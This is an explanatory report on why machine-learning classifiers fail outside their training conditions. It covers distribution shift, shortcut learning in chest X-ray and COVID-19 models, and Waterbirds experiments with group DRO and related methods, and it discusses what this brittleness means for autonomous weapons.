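# Brittleness of machine-learning systems outside their training conditions, and what it means for autonomous weapons

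## What brittleness is and where it comes from

Brittleness in machine learning is a sharp loss of performance when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training data. A program trained to identify animals in photographs from ten wildlife cameras may make twice as many mistakes on photographs from an eleventh. Researchers have documented the problem in medicine, driving and many other civilian uses, and it has become one of the main technical issues in the debate over autonomous weapons. Some people conclude that states should ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Others think that testing and limits on use can contain the problem, or that a machine only has to make fewer errors than a soldier would. Each of these positions relies on some explanation of why a system that did well in testing fails later.

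### Training and the held-out test

To build a classifier, engineers collect examples. Each example pairs an input x, say a photograph, with a label y, say "tank". The usual mathematical picture treats these pairs as draws from a probability distribution P(x, y), the training distribution, which fixes the mix of inputs and labels and how often each combination turns up. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make its average error on the n examples as small as possible:

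average error = (1/n) × [ℓ(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + ℓ(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

Here f(x) is the model's answer for input x, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. This standard procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

A model can achieve a low error on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold some data back for testing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice, which is to split the available data at random, train on one part and score the model on the other. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. The test therefore exposes memorising but cannot expose a rule that works only on data from that distribution.

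D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, liken the held-out test to a contract that covers average performance on future data from the training distribution. It does not cover data from anywhere else. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes a similar point about training. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) measures error only on data from the training source, so by definition it does not determine performance on other data. An input or test that the training distribution does not cover is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

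In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much worse an image classifier can perform in places it was not trained on. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 fixed wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the cameras, then tested it on pictures taken by those ten on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. With empty frames removed, the network misclassified 19.06% of pictures from the familiar cameras and 41.04% from the new ones. The region was the same and the overall mix of species was similar, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the difference. Scenery does not seem to explain all of it either. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at the new cameras was still more than double.

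### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the conditions of use. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

and the common names for shifts depend on which factor changes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three of them this way.

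In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while P(y | x), the probability of each label for a given input, stays the same. For example, a vision model trained on daytime pictures might be used at night, when a tank looks different but should still be labeled a tank.

In a label shift, the frequency of each class, P(y), changes while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. Tanks might make up half of the training pictures but only one in fifty of the vehicles on a real road, though they look the same in both. If a classifier is right about 90% of tanks and 90% of trucks, and it sees 20 tanks and 980 trucks, it will flag 18 of the tanks and 98 of the trucks as tanks, so about five in six of its "tank" reports will be wrong.

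In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, a militia might adopt a model of pickup truck that counted as civilian the month before.

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups within the data, while each group looks the same as before. Night pictures might be 5% of the training set and half of what the camera records in use. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents the training distribution as a weighted mixture of groups, Σ α_g P_g, and the distribution in use as Σ β_g P_g, with the same groups but different weights. These categories overlap, and papers use the terms differently. For instance, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses "subpopulation shift" for a change in P(y) alone.

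### Tanks on sand, trucks on grass

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 pictures of tanks, 950 on sand and 50 on grass, and 1,000 pictures of trucks, 950 on grass and 50 on sand. A rule that labels every vehicle on sand a tank and every vehicle on grass a truck gets 1,900 of the 2,000 pictures right, or 95%. A rule that uses only the vehicle's shape gets 90% right on any ground, because dust, distance and camouflage sometimes hide the shape.

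ERM minimizes only average error, which is lower for the ground rule. The ground rule will also do better on a random held-out test, because about 95% of the held-out vehicles also stand on the expected ground. But it is wrong about every one of the 100 vehicles in the two small groups, which the average error doesn't show.

If half the tanks and half the trucks in a new place stand on sand and the rest on grass, the ground rule is right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while the shape rule is still right 90% of the time. If the link is reversed, with 95% of tanks on grass and 95% of trucks on sand, the ground rule is right only 5% of the time. In general, the ground rule's accuracy equals the share of vehicles standing on the ground that was typical for their type in training, so it beats the shape rule only when that share is above 90%.

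In this example, even a network that makes the best possible use of both cues on the training distribution would give the same answers as the ground rule. Suppose the two cues err independently, and a vehicle with the shape of a tank is standing on grass. The shape gives odds of 9 to 1 for a tank, and the grass gives odds of 19 to 1 for a truck. Combined, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of a truck, or about 68%, so the network follows the ground whenever the cues disagree.

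The link between sand and tanks is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but not reliably in use. The vehicle's shape is a core feature, meaning that it goes with the label in every condition that matters. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation instead of core features. Barsbey and colleagues formalise the distinction by splitting the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the label, the distribution of the core part is the same in training and in use, while that of the spurious part changes. In the example, a tank has a 90% chance of showing a recognisable tank shape in every condition, while its chance of standing on sand goes from 95% to 50% to 5%.

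The example is a military analogue of a thought experiment in Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In the thought experiment, most cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most camels in deserts, and the trained network then fails on cows at the beach. Beery and colleagues found something close to this in practice when they ran cow photographs through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99. For a cow at the seaside, its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

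Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that randomly shuffling the data before the split makes the problem worse. If 95% of tanks stood on sand in one region and 60% in another, the difference would suggest that sand is not part of what makes something a tank. Pooling and shuffling the pictures hides that difference.

### Shortcuts that only tie with the intended rule

In the tank example the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule, but a network can also learn a shortcut that scores only as well. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would fit these data equally well. The network learned position, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but no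 better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes. A convolutional network would have ruled out this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the type of model as well as on the data.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. They retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting point. The resulting models scored equally well on the ordinary test but differently on tests of conditions that matter in practice, so two models trained on the same data can fail in different situations.

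How often this happens is less clear. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts in real data, found that performance varied only slightly more between models outside the training distribution (an average standard deviation of 2.6%) than inside it (2.0%), excluding two datasets with small test groups. The difference may be small because the benchmark's training data come from several sources and it supplies out-of-distribution data for choosing among models. These figures measure only the spread between models, which can be small even when all of them do badly.

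There is also direct evidence that how often a cue agrees with the label is enough to push networks towards shortcuts. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers made two copies of a set of images and added an artificial cue that agreed with the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They trained one model on this balanced set and another on a version skewed by repeating some of the images. The second model relied more on the cue, even though the repeats added no new pictures.

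### Missing conditions, skewed conditions and wrong labels

"Bad data" can mean several problems that need different fixes. Data are incomplete when a condition is absent, for example when no picture shows a tank in snow. If the pictures all come from a desert, adding more from the same desert will not fix this. Yang and colleagues treat incompleteness separately from imbalance because the missing condition has zero probability in training. They consider incompleteness harder to handle and more common in real data.

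The gap can lie inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system's makers declare it fit to operate. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built to read traffic signs in Europe. A rare European sign, unlike a Chinese one, falls inside the car's declared domain, but the model may fail to learn it from a handful of pictures.

Data are biased when the conditions are present but in misleading proportions, as when 95% of the tanks are on sand. The 50 tanks on grass are at least in the training set, and some training methods give such rare cases more weight.

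Wrong labels are a separate fault. If annotators marked armoured troop carriers as tanks, the held-out test contains the same mistakes, and a model earns part of its high score by repeating them. Wrong labels also weaken out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which is meant to flag inputs on which a model should not be trusted. Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues in which unreliable training labels clearly reduced the performance of 20 OOD detection methods, in ways that were hard to predict.

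### Which weapons the argument concerns

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A United Nations group of governmental experts, the GGE on LAWS, has worked for years on a formal definition. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In a working paper for the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC (2026)) urged states to keep the definition in the draft report, calling it workable and principled. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners use a similar definition. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), for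 example, describes systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input.

In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair clarified that the definition still covers a system if military staff name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The definition would therefore cover a drone ordered to destroy any tank in a given area, and the drone's classifier would determine which objects are tanks.

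A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person who decides. The same brittle classifier can be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. In decision support, its mistake is a bad suggestion, which the person may catch if they have enough time and some independent information.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, since a remote operator may make every targeting decision. Since the 1970s, ships have carried radar-guided guns that fire on incoming missiles by criteria their operators set. Hand-written rules can also fail in unforeseen conditions, but an engineer can read them and work out what they will catch. Nobody wrote down the rule a learned classifier uses, and its score on held-out data does not show whether that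 rule concerns vehicles or sand. The argument from brittleness therefore applies to weapons with learned components.

War is a hard setting for such components. Data are scarce because some conditions are too dangerous or too expensive to record, and conditions change with the season, the front line and the equipment on both sides. The enemy can also adapt. If he discovers that a classifier relies on sand, he can park his tanks on grass, creating the reversed case in which the ground rule scores 5%. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) found a related difficulty in data on malware and network intrusions. Old data lose their value, but a model trained only on recent data has less to learn from, which limits its performance. They recommend estimating how fast the data lose value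 and using that to estimate a shelf life, after which the system needs complete retraining.

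## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

This kind of failure is easier to study in hospitals than on battlefields. Hospitals keep large archives of labelled images, and researchers can test a model on images from a second hospital, where the conditions differ but the disease is the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used three such archives to test a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

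The archives held 158,323 images: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. This gap is partly due to differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana images came from outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because Mount Sinai cases were labelled positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

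The study scored each network by its AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Pooled NIH and Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
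| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained on one hospital's images did worse on the other hospital's images than on its own. Neither did significantly worse on images from Indiana, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a modest drop. The network trained on both archives had the highest score on held-out images from those archives, 0.931, but also the largest fall, to 0.815 on the Indiana images. When Zech and colleagues set it to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images in the held-out set and 23% of those from Indiana.

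### Why the hospital predicts the disease

A separate network, trained only to name the hospital, correctly identified it for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. In a sample of NIH images, about 36 of the 49 regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

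Suppose that a cloudy patch on the lung is five times as common in images with pneumonia as in images without it. Seeing the patch multiplies the odds of pneumonia by five, which raises the probability from 34.2% to 72% at Mount Sinai, but only from 1.2% to about 6% at NIH. A network that minimises its average error on the pooled images therefore gains a lot by working out where each image came from. This works as long as the images keep coming from those two hospitals in the same proportions. At a third hospital, a similar token or scanner may go with a quite different mix of patients.

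Recognising the hospital can greatly raise a model's pooled AUC. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pooled images with pneumonia, and NIH supplied 80% of those without. If every image with pneumonia is paired with every image without it, about 73% of the pairs set a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it. A model gets all of these pairs right by ranking Mount Sinai above NIH. Zech and colleagues tested a model that ignored the images and used only the pneumonia rate at each hospital. It scored 0.861, well above what either single-site network had scored on images from its own hospital.

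Now suppose that a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and within each hospital ranks images as well as the jointly trained network did. Both images come from Mount Sinai in about 18% of pairs and from NIH in about 7%. In the last 2%, an NIH case faces a healthy Mount Sinai image, and the model is wrong. Its AUC would be

0.73 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.805 + 0.07 × 0.733 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.93

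which is almost exactly what the joint network scored. Within each hospital, that network was no better at diagnosis than the single-site networks (0.805 against 0.802 at Mount Sinai, and 0.733 against 0.750 at NIH). Recognising the hospital is enough to account for the whole rise.

An experiment in the same study makes it likely that the network worked this way, though the arithmetic alone does not prove it. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. Dividing the cases unevenly therefore raised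 the pooled score considerably but seems to have made the network worse elsewhere.

The same problem can occur within a single hospital. A network could distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient portable scans from its emergency-department ones with 100% accuracy, and the pneumonia rates were 41.1% for inpatient scans and 32.8% for emergency scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they reviewed the images manually. Military radar images can similarly contain telltale backgrounds.

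### COVID-19 detectors and their heat maps

In 2020 many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on whatever X-rays they could find. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out that several had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly.

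DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this set-up with 408 positive images, collected mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and used the NIH archive for the negatives. They also built a second dataset from two archives in the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from similar places. Networks trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset. On the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so the networks lost roughly half their margin over guessing.

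The drop remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because images that appear in papers probably show clearer signs of disease, so different labelling might have caused the drop. Simpler models did no better. This makes their evidence for shortcuts stronger than that in the pneumonia study, which simply compared hospitals, where labelling rules also differed.

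The researchers looked for shortcuts using image attribution, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. Their method gradually changes a reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel along the way. The resulting heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, image corners and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to assess COVID-19.

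A heat map shows which part of an image a network responds to, but someone still has to guess which feature there matters. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images as positive ones and positive images as negative ones. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and image borders too. The detectors usually assigned the redrawn images to the opposite class.

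The most direct evidence comes from editing images by hand. In one pair, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. The estimate for the positive image fell slightly but stayed at about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue.

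These models were reconstructions. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that research groups publish instructions for building their models but usually not the trained models themselves. He and his colleagues followed such instructions and varied the details to produce hundreds of models. The result therefore applies to a common way of building these models, and a particular published detector could have performed somewhat better or worse.

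### Detecting and repairing shortcuts now

Methods for finding shortcuts have improved in the several years since those two studies. With heat maps, a person had to inspect images one by one and recognise the cue, which works for a metal token but not for the faint signs of a patient's sex spread across a chest X-ray.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inspection with a statistical test called OSCAR. The test requires the suspect network, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to identify the suspected cue, such as sex. It divides each image into blocks, ranks the blocks by how much they contribute to each network's answer, and takes each block's median rank across the test set. It then measures the correlation between the suspect network's ranking and the sex-identifying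 network's ranking, after removing what the reference network's ranking explains. A correlation near 1 suggests that the suspect network relies on the regions that reveal sex.

The researchers tried OSCAR on photographs of faces, where they tied hair colour to gender; on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, where they tied fluid around the lungs to sex; and on brain scans, where they tied Alzheimer's disease to sex. In the faces and X-rays, only 50 of 10,000 training images were exceptions to the link. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers raised the share of exceptions towards 40%, the X-ray correlation fell towards zero, as it should if the test measures reliance on the shortcut.

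They also found that a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the internal features of the balanced X-ray network almost as well (AUC 0.909) as from those of the most skewed one (0.924). A network can contain information about a cue without relying on it for the diagnosis, so the 99.95% hospital-recognition figure on its own shows only that the shortcut was available.

Repair was less successful. Achara and colleagues used the OSCAR maps to weaken a trained network's response to the suspect regions, then measured accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. On faces, this accuracy rose from 21% to 75% for one type of network and from 17% to 38% for another. On chest X-rays, it rose from 26% to 30% for the first type and fell from 35% to 33% for the second. The researchers suggest that the fluid appears in different places in different patients, so a fixed map cannot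 pick out the right regions.

Changing the training works better. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared methods that split a network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the confounder, an outside factor that is correlated with the disease in the data. A penalty during training discourages the two parts from sharing information. The paper tested the methods on handwritten digits, retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, and CheXpert X-rays, again with fluid as the target and sex as the confounder. In each training set, 95% of the images followed the link between target and confounder, and one of the tests reversed that link.

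On the reversed X-ray test, standard training scored an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing the training data by repeating the rare combinations raised this to 0.84, and the best disentanglement methods reached 0.85, a difference well within the variation between runs. Disentanglement seemed to help more on the retinal scans, where standard training scored 0.74, rebalancing 0.90, and rebalancing combined with one of the penalties 0.98. Some penalties did very little by themselves, and two left the X-ray score at 0.49.

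These are large gains, but the researchers knew which confounder to remove, had a label for it on every training image, and had some images that broke the link. The first COVID-19 dataset had no such images to repeat, because no NIH image was positive. DeGrave and colleagues note that a popular family of methods for adapting models to new data sources fails for the same reason. Müller and Berens also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once training removes the first.

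### Would more hospitals and local checks solve it?

A developer could reply that these failures came from too few hospitals and too little checking. Training on images from many sites would make any single scanner or token a less reliable guide, and each hospital could test the product on its own patients before using it. The pneumonia study offers some support for this. The network trained on both archives scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-site networks. The confidence intervals overlap, but the result suggests that pooling data helps even when the network also learns a shortcut from it.

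The mix of cases each site contributes matters as well as the number of sites. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution should supply both positive and negative cases. That would have prevented the worst of the COVID-19 problem, but NIH and Mount Sinai each supplied both, and the difference in their rates of positive cases was enough to create a shortcut. Müller and Berens doubt that merging data from more hospitals will be enough, because merging can itself create strong links between source and diagnosis. In the engineered experiment, balancing the rates across sites removed the gap between the pooled and outside scores, but factors that nobody recorded cannot be balanced this way.

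Careful curation seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests of four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. The tests detected such differences in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, they could reveal only the kinds of shortcut they were designed to detect.

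Local revalidation has a stronger case because it does not require anyone to know what the shortcut is. A buyer who tested the model in Indiana would have learned not to expect an AUC of 0.931. But revalidation needs enough local cases, and with only 39, the 95% confidence interval for the joint network's AUC ran from 0.745 to 0.885. Revalidation also needs repeating. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one dataset scored 0.67 on another from the same institution that extended about a year later.

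A local test can also miss a shortcut that works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at outside hospitals, so part of the 0.76 or 0.70 may have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues suggest that a network trained to diagnose collapsed lungs may learn to detect the chest tube used to treat them. It could score well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. To catch this, a hospital would have to test the network separately on untreated patients.

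A hospital can do that from its own records before it switches the software on, but an army moving into new terrain may not get confirmed images of the vehicles there until after it has used the weapon.

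## The Waterbirds experiment and methods for training against spurious correlations

Hospital archives differ in scanners, patients and labelling rules all at once, so it is hard to measure the effect of any single cue. Researchers therefore also build datasets with one spurious correlation of known strength and use them to compare training methods. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of this kind that many later papers have used.

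### Four groups of birds

The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background:

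| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give the same four counts but assign them to the groups differently. This report follows Sagawa and colleagues, who state that the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images.

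A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would misclassify 56 of 4,795 images, lowering its average accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points. One that used only the background would misclassify all 240 birds on mismatched backgrounds and still be 95% accurate.

A random test set would contain very few mismatched birds, so in the Waterbirds test set half the birds of each type are on each background. Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy separately in each of the four groups. Their average accuracy weights the four results by group size in training, so it is close to the accuracy on an ordinary held-out test. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four results.

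The Waterbirds experiment used a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. After further training on Waterbirds with ERM, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

Accuracy on any mixture of the four groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports all four group accuracies for an ERM model with settings chosen to favour the worst group. The model correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy is therefore 97.3% on the training mixture, 85.4% if the four groups are equally common, and about 73% if every bird is on the wrong background.

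### Minimising the largest group loss

Let L_g be the average penalty on the training images in group g. The quantity that ERM minimises on Waterbirds is then

0.730 L(landbird, land) + 0.220 L(waterbird, water) + 0.038 L(landbird, water) + 0.012 L(waterbird, land)

so errors on waterbirds on land barely affect it. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the four losses instead:

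minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the numbers the network learns during training. The method needs a group label for every training image, but the network never receives that label as an input.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

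1. Pick a group g at random and an image from it, and compute the penalty ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Change the network by θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the direction in which the penalty rises fastest.

The constants η_q and η_θ set the size of the steps. Suppose that η_q is 0.01, that the two groups start with equal weights, and that the penalty stays at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for landbirds on land. After each group has come up 100 times, the weight for waterbirds on land is about 6.7 times the weight for landbirds on land. The network then changes much more in response to waterbirds on land, until their penalty falls.

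The new objective was not enough by itself. With ordinary settings, both ERM and group DRO trained the network until it classified nearly every training image correctly. By then the loss was close to zero in every group, so group DRO had almost nothing left to rebalance. On Waterbirds, its worst-group test accuracy was 76.9%, better than ERM's, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, both methods scored 41.1%. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and very few of the blond people in the training set are men. The network had fitted the rare training images without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

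Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, made a large difference. One form adds a penalty λ‖θ‖² on the size of the network's internal numbers, and the researchers raised λ from 0.0001 to 1. Another is early stopping, which here meant a single pass through the training images. On Waterbirds, the test accuracies were:

| Training | ERM average | ERM worst group | Group DRO average | Group DRO worst group |
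|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ERM much worse on the smallest groups. A network that cannot fit every image can keep its average error low by misclassifying the rare ones. Under the strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

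Small groups also tend to have a wider gap between training and test results. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Under the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

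After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group and 93.5% on average, compared with 63.7% and 97.0% for ERM. Because of its lower average, group DRO would make about 170 more mistakes in every 4,795 images with the training mixture. It is the better choice where mismatched birds are common, because its accuracy should stay at about 91% or higher whatever the mixture of groups. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for models trained with ERM, in which some reliance on a spurious cue can reduce error on the training distribution.

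### Why networks take the easier cue

The label in Waterbirds depends only on the species, so the bird is in principle a perfect cue and a better one than the background. Networks trained with ERM still rely heavily on the background. This seems to be partly due to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules rather than complex ones.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this tendency can be. They measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. In one artificial dataset, each example had 50 features, any one of which predicted the label perfectly. A single cut separated the two classes along the first feature, but each of the other 49 required four cuts because the classes lay in five alternating bands.

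The researchers then shuffled the first feature among the examples, which destroyed its link to the label, and the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling the other 49 made no difference, so the networks had used only the simplest cue. Similarly, networks trained on images that showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck used only the digit.

In another version, Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple cue, so that a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while the complex cues still predicted the label perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple cue. Unlike the shortcut in the example of tanks on sand, this one had a higher average error than the alternative, so the cause must lie in how training searches for a rule as well as in what it minimises.

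Several studies reviewed in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks learn simple functions before complex ones, which suggests an explanation for Waterbirds. Once a network has learned the background, it gets 95% of the images right. Those images then add little to the penalty, so there is less pressure to learn about birds, and the network can memorise the other 240 images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) offers some support for this. It showed that, in a simplified linear setting, a preference for memorising fewer examples can make very large models worse on minority groups. In experiments on two image datasets, larger models also did worse on minority groups, even though average error fell.

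However, a network that relies on the easy cue may still have learned the harder one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with ERM on images where 95% of birds were on the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. They also repeated the stacked-image experiment with the digit agreeing with the label in 99% of training images instead of all of them, and could recover the harder cue from the network's internal features with high accuracy. Shah and colleagues had tested only perfect agreement, so their result may be an extreme case.

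### Cheaper methods

Group DRO needs a group label on every training image, which can be expensive, and it takes a lot of tuning. Several simpler methods perform nearly as well.

The most obvious method is upweighting, which draws training examples equally often from each group. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land then comes up about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues found that this raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0%. It did not help on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. Worst-group accuracy there was 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. The fixed weights seem to have emphasized the rarest group too much, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights as the losses change.

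Subsampling discards images until all the groups are the same size. On Waterbirds this leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet a network trained on them reaches 89.1% accuracy on its worst group. In a study of very large models, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that subsampling the majority can work where upweighting the minority fails. Subsampling removes most of the images in which the background matches the bird, so the network has less to gain from using the background as a shortcut. With fewer images to fit, the shortcut also spares it less memorising.

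Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice (JTT), which needs no group labels on the training images. It trains a model with ERM for a limited time and collects the training images that this model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the full training set, with those images repeated many times. On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of its errors, about 16 times their share of the training set. The second model's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%.

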